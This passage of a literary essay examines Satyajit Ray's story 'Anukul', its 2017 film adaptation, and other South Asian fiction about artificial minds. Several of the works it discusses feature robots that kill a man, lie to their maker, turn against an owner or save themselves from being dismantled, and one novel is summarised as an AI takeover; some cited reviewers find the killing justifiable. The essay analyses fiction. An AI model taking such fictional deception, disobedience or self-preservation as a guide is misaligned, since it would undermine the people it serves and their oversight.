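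The addition also creates a problem Ray didn't have. Film Companion objects that the shock makes no sense in a city full of people who hate robots, since half the population would be dead and the company would not have survived. Ray's supplier can say that no such case has come up, which is believable because his customers are well-off households that want a polite servant. Ghosh's robots are common and resented, yet can still kill anyone who lashes out at them. The same review finds the servants' union character too obvious and unnecessary, but without him Nikunj would have nobody to lie to and Anukul would miss that lesson.

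Ghosh is fairly relaxed about the technology. He told Deodhar that people can succumb to it or harness it, and that this is a process of evolution in which "eventually the weaker dies out". His plot illustrates this grimly when the character who couldn't adapt dies, while Nikunj, who loses his teacher's salary to one robot, gains a fortune through another.

### A warning or a sympathetic portrait?

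Reviewers disagree about whether the film is menacing or warm. Film Companion calls it ominous and compares it to the origin story of a robot uprising, with Anukul as the impressionable young leader, and Kahlon is left with a sense of foreboding. The Movie Blog's *Anukul (2017)* finds the last scene haunting but describes Anukul as amiable and even loving. The Statesman describes a friendship between man and robot that goes beyond mechanical service. NDTV's *Anukul* (2017) calls the film "half touching and half creepy", and a blog review, *Anukul: Short Film Review* (2021), says it will probably leave viewers aghast yet warm-hearted.

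*Artificial intelligence in Indian films* (2022), published in the journal *Short Film Studies*, is closer to the pessimists. It describes the film's world as posthuman, with robots that have gained rights and may displace people altogether, and discusses some of the resulting ethical and legal concerns. This reading fits the job losses well but Ratan's death less well, because a human taught Anukul how to judge right and wrong, left him with a drunk and violent man, and collected the money. Humans are more involved in this killing than in the one in Ray's story, where the employer was reading the newspaper.

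Deodhar defends Anukul and Nikunj most explicitly, writing that viewers will end up rooting for Anukul and that what the two do isn't good but seems justifiable because the odds against them were unfair. Ghosh replied that morality is very subjective and that Ray never tells his readers what is right and wrong.

But this defence works equally well for Ratan. He lost his job to a robot before Nikunj did, and he had no machine at home to improve his prospects. He is also a violent drunk, which makes him easy to dislike, but if unfair odds don't excuse his attack with the iron, they can't excuse killing him. Audiences may well root for Anukul anyway, since Chatterjee plays him as curious and gentle and Ghosh keeps the death off screen. That makes the film a more worrying warning, because viewers who forgive him are also judging by the heart.

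## Where does "Anukul" stand among South Asian stories about artificial minds?

When Ray wrote "Anukul", Bengali authors had been writing science fiction for about 150 years. In 1835, Kylas Chunder Dutt, an eighteen-year-old student, published a story about a revolt against British rule in 1945. By the 1920s, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Bengal* entry, magazines for teenagers were regularly printing science fiction, partly to interest readers in science.

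The usual Bengali name for the genre, kalpavigyan, joins the words for imagination and science. The term can also cover science essays and biographies of scientists, and the stories often mix science with Hindu mythology. The writer and editor Adrish Bardhan coined the word, but sources disagree about when. SF Encyclopedia gives 1962, while Dip Ghosh, who edits the online magazine *Kalpabiswa*, told Bhatia in a 2022 interview that it was around 1975. Ray's first robot appeared before either date.

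Bardhan founded *Ashchorjo*, the subcontinent's first science fiction magazine, in January 1963. Scroll.in reports that Ray guided him and later named the magazine's successor, *Fantastic*. Ray also wrote one part of a four-author serial for All India Radio, and he backed Bardhan's science fiction film club. Film Companion's *The Short-lived Glory of Satyajit Ray's Sci-Fi Cine Club* mentions a screening of Hitchcock's *The Birds* that drew 1,600 people.

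*Ashchorjo* carried translations of Asimov, so Ray very probably knew the laws of robotics long before he wrote about a robot who breaks the first of them. It would take a statement from Ray to settle whether he meant "Anukul" as a reply to Asimov.

Bardhan and his colleagues hoped to win adult readers for the genre. *Imaginary Science and Cultural Signs* (Maity, 2019), a dissertation on Bengali science fiction, describes editors paying the printing costs themselves and carrying copies on local trains. But they didn't win over adults, and kalpavigyan remained mostly for readers aged about ten to nineteen. Bengali custom discouraged sex and heavy violence in such stories. Ray wrote for the same readers, which may be one reason Nibaran dies out of sight.

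### Ray's other thinking machines

Ray's best-known robots and computers before Anukul appear in his stories about Professor Shonku, an inventor who works alone in the small town of Giridih and records his adventures in a diary. Ray said he based Shonku on Arthur Conan Doyle's Professor Challenger and on a scientist-explorer in a parody by his father, Sukumar Ray.

In "The Diary of a Space Traveller" (1961), Shonku builds the robot Bidhushekhar and takes him into space. Shonku is sure that Bidhushekhar cannot think independently, but before they land on Mars the robot warns him of terrible danger, and the Martians do attack. Biswas adds that Bidhushekhar later tells a lot of lies about the inhabitants of another planet, Tafa, and runs away. Shonku did not design him to protect or deceive his maker.

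In "Professor Shonku and Robu" (1968), Shonku makes a robot for about 330 rupees. Robu is cross-eyed, with a fixed lopsided smile, and can solve difficult mathematical problems within ten seconds. Shonku takes him to Heidelberg to show him to the German scientist Paumer. Another roboticist, Borgelt, offers to buy Robu and takes Shonku prisoner when he refuses. *Locating Postcolonial Hero In Bangla Speculative Fiction (Part III)* (Moulick, 2023) recounts how Robu then seizes Borgelt from behind and pulls off his head. This "Borgelt" turns out to be an android that had locked up the real one. Robu knew that his maker was in danger because Paumer had set up a telepathic link between them.

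Readers of "Robu" briefly believe that a robot has torn a man's head off to help his master, until Ray reveals that the victim was a machine. Eighteen years later, in "Anukul", a robot does kill a man, and the robot's master benefits.

The computer in "Compu" (1978) can answer 500 million questions, play chess and bridge, and dispense medicine. It also acquires thought and feeling, though Shonku says that both are beyond it. Judging by Biswas's account, Compu is not a threat to anyone. The most hostile behaviour Biswas reports is a rude reply to someone who asks an easy question, in which Compu tells the person that it is foolish to ask when you know the answer.

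Shonku notices that his inventions often do things he never built them to do, and he wonders whether an unseen force is working through him. Ray had some sympathy with this idea, and in a 1983 interview that Maity quotes, he said there may be a cosmic design "somewhere which we don't know". In the Shonku stories, a machine that does more than it was designed to do is mainly a cause for wonder, even when it misbehaves.

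"Anukul" puts this kind of machine in an ordinary house and leaves out its inventor. Shonku made Bidhushekhar and Robu himself, and he still has a human servant, Pralhad. Even the servant of inhuman strength in Ray's "Professor Hijibijbij" (1971) works for the mad scientist who created him. Nikunja has no idea how Anukul works, and the man who hires Anukul out apparently doesn't either. FactorDaily describes the setting as a future much like the present, except that people can pick up a robot servant at a shop.

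SF Encyclopedia identifies the kindly inventor who doesn't care about money as a regular figure in Bengali science fiction, there partly to teach young readers to serve the nation through science. Shonku fits this description and strongly opposes mass production. In "Anukul", a company that rents out lethal robots by the month takes his place, which removes a safeguard. Ray had already given Shonku a pistol that vaporises any living thing, but Shonku decides when to fire it, while Anukul himself controls the weapon in his finger.

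A machine's appearance may matter too. Of these machines, the two that can pass for human, Borgelt's double and Anukul, do the most harm to people. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that Ray found a machine more disturbing when nobody could tell it from a person.

### Empathy in place of control?

Das (2022), in *Intelligence beyond artificiality*, argues that Ray's robots offer a postcolonial alternative to Western ones. The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning drudgery or servitude, and became widely known through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* Das sees the same idea of mastery in Asimov's three laws, which he compares to imperial control, and thinks that a fear of the servants taking over runs through Western robot stories. Ray, by contrast, gives his machines dignity, and empathy allows his humans to live with them. On this view, Nibaran behaves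 like a colonial master, and his death can be called "the death of Imperialism".

The best evidence for this is that in the Bengali text, as Das points out, Vinay Pakrashi calls Anukul *tui* instead of *tumi*. Bengali has several words for "you". *Apni* is respectful, *tumi* is familiar, and *tui* is for intimates, small children and people the speaker looks down on. English has only "you", so the translation can't reproduce the insult. When Anukul promises rudeness in return for rudeness, he probably means that he will call Vinay *tui* as well. A servant who did that would be claiming to be the equal of his master's friend.

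The pronoun supports Das's point about dignity, but it doesn't show that the quarrel is colonial. Bengali employers could also call Bengali servants *tui*, so the word need not reflect British rule, and Vinay is just as rude to his other servants. Nibaran is a retired Bengali lawyer who quotes the Gita and sings Tagore, both badly. Snobbery about servants is enough to explain his behaviour, though he could also stand for a local elite that inherited the habits of its former rulers. Das also hears the voice of independent India in the supplier's phrase "our robots", but any shopkeeper might use "our" for the goods he sells.

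Das's claim that the robots are not substitutes for human labour is harder to defend. He points out that Anukul can't cook or run errands. But when Nikunja can no longer afford Anukul, he starts looking for a human to do the job.

The killing is harder to reconcile with Das's theory. Das is right that courtesy works, since people who are polite to Anukul come to no harm. But Das leaves out the inheritance. If Nibaran's death represents the end of an empire, it is odd that his money goes to his nephew while Anukul still brings the bath water and the agency still controls him. Nor did empathy replace control in Nibaran's case. Nikunja told Nibaran never to raise his hand to Anukul, and Anukul enforced that rule with a fatal electric shock.

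Das does not discuss "Robu", in which Borgelt's robot double, the kind of robot Das considers Western, has overthrown its maker and locked him up. A defender of Das could reply that the rebellious robot is German and the loyal one Indian, so the story contrasts a humane Indian science with a European one that has lost control of its creation. Moulick reads the story in roughly this way, as a victory for a scientist from a formerly colonised country over a European antagonist.

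This reading has some merit, because Shonku takes Robu to Germany hoping to bring glory to India. But Robu comes to the rescue only because of the telepathic link that Paumer, another German, created. Ray put a good European scientist and a bad European machine in the same story. He also wrote an Indian robot, Bidhushekhar, who lies to his maker about Tafa. Das compares the bond between Shonku and Bidhushekhar to that of father and son, but doesn't mention these lies.

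The Western side of the contrast is also too simple, because Asimov wrote many sympathetic robots. In "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), a household robot spends two centuries trying to persuade people to recognise him as human, and he kills no one. Ray's Anukul has as much dignity but is considerably more dangerous.

### Machines elsewhere in South Asia

In the same decade as "Anukul", the Tamil writer and engineer Sujatha serialised *En Iniya Iyanthira* ("My Dear Machine"), about a robot dog called Zeno. The novel takes place in 2021, when India has become a surveillance state under a president called Jiva. Zeno's owner, a revolutionary named Ravi, tricks a woman called Nila into a plot to assassinate Jiva, who turns out to be a hologram. Ravi makes Nila president, expecting to control her, but Zeno has become attached to her and warns her about him. Ravi takes the dog apart, has its chip burned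 and gives Nila a replica that can only bark and wag its tail. He doesn't know that Zeno has planned for this and saved itself.

Ganapathy Doré (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Indian Fiction*, reads Sujatha's story as one about masters and slaves, in which Zeno resembles an ordinary citizen who learns to think and stops obeying politicians. Sujatha clearly sympathizes with disobedience. Zeno turns against its owner to protect someone, whereas Anukul stays loyal to his employer and someone dies. Both machines work out more than their owners expect, but this is common in robot stories and doesn't show that either writer had read the other.

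There is better evidence that Sujatha influenced a film. Doré says that the novel inspired *Enthiran* ("Robot"), S. Shankar's Tamil blockbuster of 2010, although the plots are very different. In the film, a scientist called Vaseegaran builds Chitti, an android double of himself, to help the Indian army. Chitti falls in love with Vaseegaran's girlfriend. A rival scientist then installs a "red chip" that turns Chitti evil, and Chitti kidnaps her and tries to kill Vaseegaran. After Vaseegaran removes the chip, Chitti dismantles himself on his maker's orders.

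The robot in that ending is about as obedient as a machine can be, and Shankar treats this as a tragedy. The red chip also makes the robot's violence easy to explain, because a villain installed it and the hero can remove it. Anukul's makers sell the capacity to kill as a standard feature, and he is just as courteous after using it.

Shankar's sequel, *2.0* (2018), comes closer to the moral argument in Ghosh's film. An ornithologist kills himself in despair over the harm that phone signals are doing to birds. His ghost controls a giant bird made of mobile phones and kills people in the phone industry. Chitti, back in service, tells him that killing humans is wrong, and the ghost asks why birds' lives should count for less. Cohen (2022), in *A Posthuman Dharma*, interprets this as a clash between two kinds of dharma, one concerned only with people and the other with all living things, and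 finds both incomplete. Chitti has a principle against killing people, whereas Anukul in Ghosh's film has to rely on a schoolteacher's advice to consult his heart.

In Bangladesh, the physicist Muhammed Zafar Iqbal has been publishing science fiction since 1976 and has written more than 45 novels and story collections. Maity describes his futures as "Asimovian", full of robots and androids, and often dystopian. His villains include corrupt research agencies and American multinationals that exploit poor Bangladeshis, so the danger in his work often comes from the institutions behind the technology. The makers of Anukul resemble these institutions. Iqbal writes in Bengali, as Ray did, but according to SF Encyclopedia there is very little literary contact between the two Bengals, which is a reason not to assume that either writer influenced the other.

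The film most like "Anukul" in its setting is Ratheesh Balakrishnan Poduval's Malayalam comedy-drama *Android Kunjappan Version 5.25* (2019). A son who works abroad leaves a robot to look after his difficult old father in a Kerala village, and the father comes to love it like another son. Ray's story also has an old man, a household robot and a younger relative who brings it home, but his old man never stops resenting the robot. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, since Poduval's film is loosely based on an American one, *Robot & Frank* (2012). Poduval's robot, Kunjappan, is useful because he obeys, and the worry is how much a lonely man can come to need such a machine.

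S. B. Divya, an American novelist born in Pondicherry, takes up machine rights directly in *Machinehood* (2021). Doré summarises the novel as an AI takeover of the world. Its plot centres on a violent group called the Machinehood, which demands rights for intelligent machines. Anukul never has a political programme like this. He wants people to treat him properly, and shows no interest in what happens to the robots still in the shop.

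In "Udyogporbo", a recent Bengali story by Debajyoti Bhattacharya published in *Kalpabiswa*, religious fundamentalists rule India and lease women to men for a year at a time to have children. Some intelligent robot servants help the heroine and other women start a coup, which fails but leads to a more secretive resistance. Dip Ghosh, who names the story among his favourites from the magazine, describes it as a critique of what the future may hold. Bhattacharya's robots disobey on behalf of people who are also treated as property, whereas Anukul stands up to Vinay only for himself. Vinay presumably still addresses his human servants as *tui*.
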